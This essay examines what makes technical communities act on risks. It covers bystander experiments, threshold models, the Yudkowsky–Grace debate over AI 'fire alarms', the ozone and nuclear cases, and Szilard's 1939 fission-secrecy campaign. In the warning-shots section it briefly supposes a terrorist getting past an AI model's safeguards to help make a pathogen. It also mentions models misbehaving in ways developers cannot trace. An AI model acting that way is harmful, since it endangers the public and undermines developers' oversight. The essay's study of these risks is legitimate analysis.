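# Historical fire alarms: Szilard, Bikini Atoll, Asilomar, and when technical communities act on risk

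## Why people in groups ignore signs of danger

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a *fire alarm* is a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is acceptable. It need not be strong evidence of the danger. Most fire alarms in office buildings are false, but people usually leave anyway. The term rests on the idea that they leave because the alarm assures each of them that doing so will not look foolish. Scientists have several times had to decide whether to act on a danger that nobody could yet prove. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had shown that a bomb was possible. American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout and strengthened a campaign against testing. In 1974 molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant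 DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms), and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules.

Some of these communities acted early and others late. Part of the reason may be how people behave in groups, which psychologists have studied mostly by staging small emergencies and watching who responds.

### The smoke-filled room

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes the best known of these staged emergencies. The two New York psychologists invited students to what they said was an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters puffed white smoke through a small vent in the wall and watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would go and report it. By the end, the smoke was thick enough to make people cough.

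Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Other students sat with two actors told to notice the smoke, shrug and keep writing, and only 10% of those students reported it. The experimenters also ran eight groups of three real subjects, and somebody reported the smoke in three of those groups, or 38%.

That last figure is worse than it looks, because any of the three people in a group could have reported the smoke. If each had acted independently, with the same 75% probability as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³ = 98% of groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Even if the true rate for a lone student were only 50%, five or more of the eight groups would stay silent in only about one in 800 repetitions of the experiment.

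Real strangers inhibited one another about as much as actors told to look impassive. If each person in the groups of three had reported 10% of the time, like a student flanked by two such actors, 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of groups would have produced a report. The observed 38% is a little higher, but with eight groups, chance would easily produce that difference.

When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, the students who had stayed put said that the smoke had not come from a fire. They took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of those who stayed claimed to have paid little or no attention to the other people in the room, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in reporting from 75% to 10%.

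Some of the students guessed that the smoke was part of a psychology experiment. Those who sat alone had as much reason to guess this as those in groups, yet three quarters of them went to find someone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, later used the experiment as his model of how people respond to AI. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected that people often sit through real fire alarms too.

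### What might keep a group still

*Social proof* means taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is true or right to do. This is often sensible, since other people often know something, but it goes wrong when nobody does. Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy* (2009) quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini on a man lying in an alley, who may be having a heart attack or sleeping off a drinking bout. Passers-by look to one another for a clue, but because they prefer to appear unflustered, their glances are quick and placid. Each one sees that the others look calm and takes this as an informed judgement that nothing is wrong.

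The same habit can also help the victim. A reader's comment under *Bystander Apathy* retells Cialdini's account of his own car accident, in which he lay hurt while traffic drove past. He pointed at individual drivers and told each one what to do. They stopped at once, and drivers coming the other way saw the stopped cars and stopped too.

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Writers often give the smoke-filled room as the standard case, but the experiment cannot show whether it is one, because nobody recorded during those six minutes what each student thought and what each believed the others thought. In the standard description, each of the three students was worried and supposed that the other two were calm. The interviews fit that description badly. If the students were telling the truth,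 they looked at calm neighbours and sincerely came to believe that the smoke was harmless, which is social proof without a secretly worried majority. If they were saving face, the standard description may be right.

A claim of pluralistic ignorance needs evidence of both what people privately think and what they believe their colleagues think. Suppose an anonymous survey finds that 80% of a field's researchers are worried about some line of work, while the average researcher guesses that 20% are. That is pluralistic ignorance, and publishing the survey might change what people do. If 20% are worried and everybody guesses 20%, the quiet majority disagrees with the worried minority, and publishing the survey will change nothing. The two fields look the same from outside. For past episodes, the evidence has to come from letters, diaries and later testimony.

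*Diffusion of responsibility* is the weaker sense of duty each person feels when others present could also act. Darley and Latané isolated it in another 1968 experiment, in which students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard what sounded like one of them having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help during the seizure, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could also hear it. The students could not see one another, so calm faces could not have misled them. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, measures of the students' personality and background had little bearing on who helped.

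Diffusion of responsibility explains the smoke-filled room experiment less well, because a student who left the reporting to someone else would still be breathing the smoke. *Bystander Apathy* likewise argues against explaining the whole effect by a wish to escape blame, since the smoke might have threatened the students themselves.

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten engineers each receive a private message with the same alarming test result. Everyone now knows the result, but nobody knows that the others do, and an engineer may still be afraid of sounding foolish by speaking up. If the head of the group reads the result aloud at a meeting, the facts are the same, but each engineer now knows that the others have heard them. To test whether a lack of common knowledge was preventing action, a researcher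 would compare the two cases and see whether the announcement produces action when the private messages don't.

Experimenters can tell these mechanisms apart by varying one thing at a time. To test social proof, they change what the others visibly do and keep their number the same. To test diffusion of responsibility, they hide the others and change how many the subject believes are there. Historical cases seldom allow such clean comparisons, and in most real groups several of the mechanisms probably act together.

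### Thresholds

A group can also fail to act when nobody in it misjudges the others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be acting before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He also meant the model to cover strikes, votes and walking out of boring lectures, and he suggested describing bystanders by their "helping thresholds". He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because they have more to lose by being among the first to strike.

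Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody follows the first person, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report the first event as the work of a crowd of radicals and the second as that of a demented troublemaker among solid citizens, though the two crowds are almost identical.

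The general version takes one line of mathematics. Let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) the share acting at step t. At the next step, everyone whose threshold has been met is acting, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops where F(r) = r. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve around an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the process stalls at about 4 people. With a standard deviation of 13, it runs on to essentially all 100. The average willingness to act is the same in both groups. The wider spread just puts a few more people at the low end, and they carry the process past the point where it would have stuck.

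Readers of history can't reliably infer what people privately wanted from what their group did. If a profession stayed silent, its members may have been content, or they may have lacked one or two colleagues willing to speak up early.

How seriously should one take the case of the single missing person? Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's original article did not test the model on data, and that he assumed people obey their thresholds exactly. Under that rule a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1 waits forever, however keen its members are, because nobody has a threshold of 0. They replaced the strict rule with a probability. If a person's threshold is T percent of the group and L percent are already acting, the person acts with probability

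1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where a larger m means stricter obedience. At m = 0.2, one of their settings, a person who is one percentage point short of the threshold still acts about 45% of the time at each step. In Granovetter's second crowd, two people now have a threshold of 2 and see one rioter, so the gap soon closes. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations most of the unpredictability disappeared, and some groups with too few instigators started up on their own.

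Real people are at least that erratic, so one missing person is a weak explanation for a long silence in a large group. A more lasting obstacle, which Granovetter also recognised, is that people respond to the part of the group they can see. The next person in line may never hear that somebody has acted, which is a serious problem where work is secret.

### Two kinds of collective action problem

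A *collective action problem* is a situation in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each person has a reason not to act alone. Sometimes the reason is fear of standing out. A scientist who would gladly sign a letter with forty colleagues may not want to be its only signatory, and a public statement that the forty are willing is enough to persuade that scientist. Sometimes the reason is free riding, a problem associated with the economist Mancur Olson, in which each person would rather benefit while others do the work, however many others take part. A public signal helps much less with free riding, since news that everyone else is going to act may even make people more comfortable doing nothing.

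The number of people a task needs also matters. In the smoke-filled room, one report was enough. A strike, a petition or a research programme needs enough participants, and once it has them the holdouts do little harm. Keeping a discovery secret needs everyone, because if nineteen laboratories withhold a result and the twentieth publishes it, the secret is out.

Secrecy is hard to maintain in a large group because every member has to keep the secret. If each of 20 people independently does their part with 95% probability, a task that needs any 15 of them succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, but a task that needs all 20 succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 100 people, the probability that all of them do their part drops below 1%. Adding members therefore helps a petition, which needs only some of them to sign, but makes a secret harder to keep. Members also have an incentive to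 break secrecy, because when all the others hold back, the one who publishes gets sole credit for the discovery. Many voluntary halts to research fall between these cases. One laboratory that carries on weakens the halt, and how badly depends on whether the danger comes from the total amount of work or from any single experiment.

### Later tests of the bystander effect

The *bystander effect* is the drop in each person's readiness to help when others are present. Interest in it began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour and done nothing. Later research has questioned that story. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) call it a modern parable in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, but they regard the experiments on the bystander effect as robust.

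The experiments have held up, though the average effect is moderate. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from studies between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). As a rough conversion, if 75% of people act when alone, a little over 60% would act when others are present. If three such people decided independently, at least one would still report the danger in more than nine groups out of ten. The smoke-filled room, where only 38% of groups reported the smoke, was an extreme case. Its subjects were also watching one another rather than deciding independently, and a shared misreading can keep all three from reporting.

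The circumstances made a large difference. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when the situation was dangerous, an attacker was present or helping carried a physical risk. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were real subjects rather than passive actors. In an earlier experiment, *The unresponsive bystander*, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) found that people helped less in company when the potential danger to the victim was low, but that a second bystander made little difference when it was high. They had predicted this, reasoning that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly.

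Surveillance footage partly supports this. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average 3.76 people did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by 10%, so ten more multiplied the odds by about 2.6. Intervention rates did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

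These numbers are compatible with the laboratory result, because a victim can be fairly sure of help even when most bystanders do nothing. About 16 bystanders were present on average, and fewer than one in four of them did anything. Philpot and colleagues also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture or touch, as intervention. Earlier studies, which relied on police files or on observers in bars, found intervention in 10.8% to 73.8% of incidents, but Philpot and colleagues think those methods missed much of what happened.

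A street fight is also easier to recognise as dangerous than a trickle of white vapour. People in real house fires often behave much like the students at first. They notice a noise or a smell, find it ambiguous, and ignore it or discuss it with whoever is there. The laboratory result probably applies best when a harmless explanation is available and nobody nearby looks alarmed. Most scientific hazards start that way, as a calculation or an odd measurement that does not worry respected colleagues.

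Scientists are better placed than the students in other respects. They tend to know one another, and that seems to help. In another of the early experiments, someone helped the victim in 70% of pairs of friends and 40% of pairs of strangers. Scientists can also argue, write letters and return to a question the following year. Latané and Darley stopped their experiment after six minutes, so it doesn't show how long a group stays calm once its members start discussing what they have noticed.

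## Three accounts of what makes a technical community act

Writers on AI risk have given three accounts of what makes a technical community act on a danger. The *shared-signal account* is that groups stay passive until a signal makes it common knowledge that acting is acceptable. The *gradual-escalation account* is that concern grows in small steps, through evidence, discussion and people who speak out early, without one decisive signal. The *preparation account* is that an incident leads to action only where proposals, institutions and advocates were ready beforehand. All three include claims about the past, so past episodes can count against them.

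### Yudkowsky's missing alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a fire alarm for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the kinds of intellectual work people do. He started from the smoke-filled room experiment. People who hesitate at the sight of smoke say they weren't sure there was a fire. If that were the reason, they should hesitate even more at an alarm bell, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. They usually don't, so Yudkowsky concluded that the fear of looking foolish had been holding them back.

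He accepted that there would be signs of AGI, but expected people to be able to argue about every one. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could reasonably conclude that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He expected this to keep happening, because the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Machines can now converse fluently, and people still disagree about how far off AGI is.

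Yudkowsky offered a test for anyone who feels too unsure to act. Suppose everyone else shared your estimate, say a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and agreed on the right response. If you would then act without hesitation, uncertainty about the date is not what is stopping you. He also thought that waiting for such agreement would waste the best years for helping, because a problem everyone agrees on no longer lacks people to work on it.

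Much of his argument concerns how badly experts predict when a breakthrough will come. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Enrico Fermi doubted in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was possible, three years before he ran one. People further from the work did worse, and respected intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew.

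These examples prove less than they seem to. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The expected wait is 50 years, and it stays at 50 years until the breakthrough comes. A forecaster who says "fifty years" every year is making no mistake, yet each time there is a 1 − 0.98² = 4% chance that the breakthrough will come within two years. Among 25 such technologies, about one would arrive that soon after its experts said "fifty years", as flight did after Wilbur Wright's forecast. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, noting that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His examples do support the weaker conclusion that a confident forecast of "decades away" is poor evidence about the date. That is enough for his purpose, because he only needs to show that nobody can safely wait for the experts to feel that the time is near.

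He also had newer evidence. In Grace's survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, one group estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group gave 121 years for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation, which means nearly the same thing. Question order may explain part of the gap, because the second group first gave dates for several particular jobs and then had to place "all occupations" later than those. Even so, forecasts that depend this much on wording are a poor guide to when to start work.

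At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very distant, to name the least impressive feat that they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, they tentatively offered two: a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or more on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs had recently scored 50 to 60% on that test, and within months they had reached about 70%.

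If the shared-signal account is right, the history of scientific warnings should contain long periods in which many people worried privately and did nothing. Those periods should end when a public event makes it possible to voice the worry without embarrassment, whether or not the event adds much evidence. A community that acted on a calculation alone would count against the account.

### Grace's reply

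Grace's long 2021 reply began with real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among impassive actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing as well. In another filmed test, people heard an alarm and waited for somebody to tell them what to do, some of them growing more nervous. They moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some diners had been unwilling to leave before they had finished eating or paid. Grace was unsure how much this reluctance explained the deaths.

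She also saw a logical problem with the idea that alarms create common knowledge. If everybody knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be certain that the others think leaving is sensible, so it cannot be common knowledge that they do. It is also unclear what an alarm would make common knowledge. It can hardly be that there is a fire, because most alarms are false, and few people could say what probability of fire an alarm implies.

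Grace listed other ways an alarm might work. It may have authority behind it. Students leave a dormitory because they will get in trouble with the university if they stay, and the official who wrote that rule did so before any fire, when caution was not embarrassing. Leaving may also be a norm that cooperative people follow. Or the alarm may provide impersonal evidence, which people can point to instead of relying on their own judgement that they smell smoke. People can also commit in advance, while calm, to leaving if the alarm sounds. The unpleasant noise is another reason to leave. Her own guess was that alarms mostly help by alerting people who have not noticed a fire because they are asleep or in another part of the building, although she recalled data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake.

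Most of these mechanisms work by degrees. A survey that a worried researcher can cite makes speaking up a little easier, and so does one colleague who has already spoken. Yudkowsky could weaken his claim to say that an alarm makes each person fairly confident that the others won't laugh, which is probably true of many alarms. But lesser signals can also raise that confidence, though by a smaller amount.

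Grace also doubted that the groups in the smoke experiment were the ones making the mistake. People may be jumpy when alone and steadier in company. Three people who each find the smoke only faintly suspicious have more evidence than one person does, and the students who stayed in the room were safe.

This is the weakest part of her reply. The strangers in that room were watching one another, so their three calm faces were not independent evidence. Reporting smoke also takes only a minute's walk, so it is worth doing even if a fire is very unlikely. She was more convincing when she suggested that the pressure has little to do with fear in particular. People find it just as hard to correct a professor's equation in front of a class or to be the first to dance.

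In her view, groups get out of danger by "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", helped by people who speak early despite the embarrassment. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second sniffs and frowns, and a third gets up to look. She thought that ozone depletion, recombinant DNA and climate change had all drawn widespread concern in this way. If so, the historical record should show a few people speaking early, more joining them over time, persistent opposition, and action taken in stages.

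Grace's examples show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not that it grows fast enough. Climate change has had decades of evidence, discussion and people brave enough to speak up early, and the planet is still warming. Grace admitted that this process did not seem clearly adequate for the problem of AI.

### The ozone dates

Ozone is a good test of her claim because the main steps have clear dates. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage they predicted. Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, and in 1978 Sweden and the United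 States banned most CFC sprays.

Legislators therefore acted on a prediction within four years, seven years before anybody reported a hole in the ozone layer. Smaller groups had taken up the question before the Academy did, and Oregon acted before the Academy's report came out. That sequence is much like the one Grace describes. The report could still be called a fire alarm, since it gave officials something authoritative to cite.

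CFCs were also easier to replace as propellants in spray cans than as coolants in refrigerators, and the chemical industry resisted wider limits into the 1980s. In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFCs.

The hole did not cause everything that came after the stall. Diplomats adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. The convention set up a framework for research and further talks, but it put no limits on CFCs. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue from a research group that Grace helped to found, lists the Montreal Protocol as a result of the hole, but it wrongly lists the convention as one too.

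The discovery of the ozone hole probably sped up negotiations that were already under way, though nobody can say how long they would have taken without it. The Montreal Protocol was signed 28 months after the news of the hole, and a defender of the shared-signal account can fairly cite that timing. But countries were already negotiating through the United Nations Environment Programme, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits once it expected to profit from substitutes. The science was also still unsettled, since researchers were still flying the aircraft missions that tied the hole to CFCs when delegates signed in Montreal.

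### Preparation

John Kingdon, a political scientist, described policy change as the meeting of a problem that people can no longer ignore, a workable proposal and favourable politics. The preparation account applies this idea to disasters. One version, worked out for international agreements, names five conditions:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together
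- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a remedy that is ready for use

Two reactor accidents fit the account best. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a reactor core partly melted but released very little radiation. Around 140,000 people left the area, and American regulators tightened their rules on training and emergency planning, but no treaty followed. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. Workers at a Swedish plant detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident.

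Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had the Soviet Union as a member and a staff able to draft treaties. The conventions covered only warning other countries of an accident and helping after one, and neither set safety standards for reactors.

The record since then is mixed. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but led only to a non-binding plan. COVID-19 did far more harm in far more countries, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement.

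Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the argument rests mainly on four cases, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone and COVID-19. A reader can therefore match almost any outcome to some missing condition afterwards. The ozone case also fits imperfectly, because the evidence about the cause of the hole was incomplete when governments signed. A fairer test would be to score the conditions for the next accident before anyone knows how governments will respond.

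A 2026 list of criteria for AI incidents mostly concerns the incident itself. The criteria include whether the incident is likely, whether it would come early enough, and whether it would be vivid, sudden and surprising. They also include whether people would blame AI and then turn against its development, and whether a policy is ready. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be vivid, but investigators might never establish AI's role, and governments might respond by buying more AI for defence.

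An incident's severity is a poor predictor of how much attention it gets. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity took much notice. In 2021 a ransomware attack on billing computers led the American company Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel. The attackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but the queues at petrol stations made the attack famous. If cyberattacks get worse gradually, they may never surprise anybody. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear whether AI had played any part.

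These criteria come from people who want a halt to frontier AI development and who count an incident as a success only if it helps bring about effective restraint. If a government responded to a cyberattack by securing its water systems, it would have learned something useful, but the incident would not count as a success under these criteria.

### Incidents that people explain away

A *warning shot* is an incident that does limited harm and shows that greater harm is possible. Some people who worry about AI hope for one. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, finds this hope callous and mistaken.

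Elmore imagines an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while the family of a prominent victim would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest.

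ChatGPT was her own warning shot. She had spent years thinking about what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation, and within months of seeing one do it, she left her job in another field to start the campaign. Millions of other people tried ChatGPT and carried on as before. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the related point that one person can take a near miss as proof of danger while another takes it as proof that nothing bad happens.

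Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares go further in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), arguing that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people survive, so any disaster that serves as a warning will come from a much weaker system. Developers could then blame the disaster on that weakness. For example, if a terrorist got past a model's safeguards and used it to help make a pathogen, developers could say that a smarter model would have spotted the trick.

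Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that institutions that ignore such a serious danger probably have many faults, and that one shock won't fix them all at once. He and Soares later used COVID-19 as an example. Some biosecurity experts had warned for years about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, and researchers still dispute whether such an accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think that possibility alone should have ended the riskiest experiments, but most of that work was continuing around the world in August 2025. They acknowledge that the US government seemed inclined by then to stop funding it.

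They contrast this with the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the fault this way, and they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

All three critics are arguing against waiting, and they recommend preparation themselves. Elmore wants the public to understand the danger before anything happens, and Yudkowsky and Soares want people in government to have plans ready. They differ from the more hopeful versions of the preparation account mainly in expecting less from an incident.

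Preparation can also steer the response away from the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of September 11, 2001 to do it, although the terrorists had been based mainly in Afghanistan. Opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. AI Impacts connects the rise with mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, both of which it rates as having little relevance to the risks of genetic modification. These cases suggest that people with a plan ready have considerable influence over how an incident is interpreted.

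### Famous cases and forgotten ones

All of these arguments rely on well-known episodes, which are a biased sample. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists difficulties that some of the writers admit: nobody can rerun history with one event removed, there is only one case to learn from, and the surviving record may be skewed. The comparisons have also changed as AI has developed, with earlier works tending to look at the 1940s and more recent ones often looking at later treaties and reactor regulation. Writers seem to pick the episode that most resembles the present as they see it.

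Historians rarely write about false alarms. Suppose that over a century small groups of scientists raised 200 alarms, of which 20 concerned real dangers. Historians might write about 15 of those 20, because they had consequences, and about 5 of the 180 false ones. Someone who read all the histories would find that 75% of the alarms were right, when the true figure was 10%. Any collection of famous warnings will have the same bias. Successful precautions also make it harder to judge which alarms were right, because a disaster that people prevented looks just like one that was never coming.

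Collections of cases also consist mostly of episodes in which somebody acted. The spray-can bans of the 1970s refute the claim that people never act without a visible disaster, but such cases can't show how much a disaster or an alarm improves the odds of action. To estimate that, a historian would need to take a list of dangers chosen regardless of fame, such as every hazard that a national academy reviewed in a given decade, and record what followed each one, even if nothing did.

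Hindsight distorts single cases too. Histories of the ozone layer describe the low readings that a British station in Antarctica took in the early 1980s as the first sign of the hole. Joseph Farman, who led the work, at first suspected his ageing instrument, partly because a NASA satellite was measuring ozone over the whole planet and nobody at NASA had reported anything unusual. This was reasonable given what he knew then, but to a reader who knows the outcome, he seems to have ignored the evidence.

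## Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret, 1933–1940

Leo Szilard began to worry about atomic bombs in the 1930s, years before anyone knew of a nuclear reaction that could power one. In the spring of 1939, he and a few friends tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing fission research, and they nearly succeeded. In 1940, before anyone had built a working reactor or a bomb, physicists in the United States accepted much the same plan.

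### The chain reaction

Neutrons are particles in atomic nuclei that have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them and they can enter it easily. If a neutron sets off a reaction that releases energy and two more neutrons, and each of these sets off another reaction, the number of reactions doubles with every generation, passing a thousand after ten generations and a million after twenty. A kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so about 80 doublings would be enough to split nearly all of them. In a bomb, each generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so 80 generations take less than a millionth of a second.

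In practice, some neutrons escape, and nuclei absorb others without releasing any more. Whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further reactions each reaction causes on average. Over 80 generations, a thousand reactions die out if that average is 0.9 and increase about 2,000-fold if it is 1.1. Much of what Szilard wanted to keep secret in 1939 was evidence about whether the average could exceed 1 in uranium.

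### A patent on an unknown reaction

Szilard left Germany for England after Hitler took power in 1933. That year he had the idea that some element might give off two neutrons when one struck it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, names only one other person who thought of a neutron chain reaction before the discovery of fission, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau.

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he was wrong about the mechanism. He expected a neutron to make an atom radioactive, after which the atom would give off one or two neutrons of its own. Some of his schemes needed clumps of two or four neutrons, which nobody had observed. In one of these, reactions in carbon and beryllium would alternate, each causing exactly one more, so the chain could never have grown into an explosion. He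 also hoped that a beryllium atom would release two ordinary neutrons and some energy. The atomic masses published at the time supported him, but they were wrong, and the reaction uses up energy. An early draft mentioned uranium, but only because it was known to be radioactive, and Szilard did not know that it could split.

British law let inventors assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret. Szilard assigned his to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, and it stayed unpublished until 1949. Historians disagree about what he wanted this to achieve. In *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 archival history, Weart treats the patent as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in a 2014 interview (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that Szilard hoped to interest the British authorities enough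 that they would pay for research, and never thought a patent would stop the Germans.

Grace later wrote a report on Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *New report*, a 2015 summary of her conclusions, leaves open Szilard's purpose in patenting the technology, and says the patent neither kept it secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

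Wellerstein's reading explains the patent better, since a secret British document would not stop a German physicist who had the same idea on his own. But Szilard also wanted secrecy. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with one another. He expected most people to think this premature until it was too late.

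Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and disliked scientific secrecy. They seem to have been sincere, so this was not a case of pluralistic ignorance. They were also right that the mechanism he proposed would not work. Szilard eventually gave up on it, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

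### Ten per cent

That same month the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons turned uranium into much lighter elements. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process now called *fission*. Szilard, by then in the United States, heard the news in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist. He saw at once that the fragments would have excess neutrons, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. He cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent after all.

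Szilard wanted to reach Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the two physicists most likely to see the possibility of a chain reaction. But he went out in the rain without overshoes and spent a week or more in bed with a fever, he recalled in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. By the time he recovered, Fermi had already discussed chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington. According to Ord, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the possibility independently within about a week. Nobody could have kept the idea secret for long, but few laboratories could measure whether fission released neutrons, and how many.

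Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the 10% estimate, or refined it with better data, and still disagreed about which mistake to avoid. A scientist who announces an effect that turns out not to exist loses some reputation, so playing down a 10% chance is sensible in ordinary research. But when the effect might give Hitler a weapon, delaying publication needlessly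 does far less harm than publishing something that should have stayed secret.

Fermi's doubts were real and lasting. Byers (2002) reports in *Fermi and Szilard* that the physicist Mark Oliphant found Fermi uninterested in atomic bombs as late as spring 1941.

### The campaign of spring 1939

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris. He explained that neutrons from fission might make possible a chain reaction, and then extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He said he would send a cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about something else and mentioned that he was studying uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was. He did not mention secrecy. The French took Szilard's letter to be one man's private idea, and learned from Fermi's that they had a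 competitor. When no cable came for weeks, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan.

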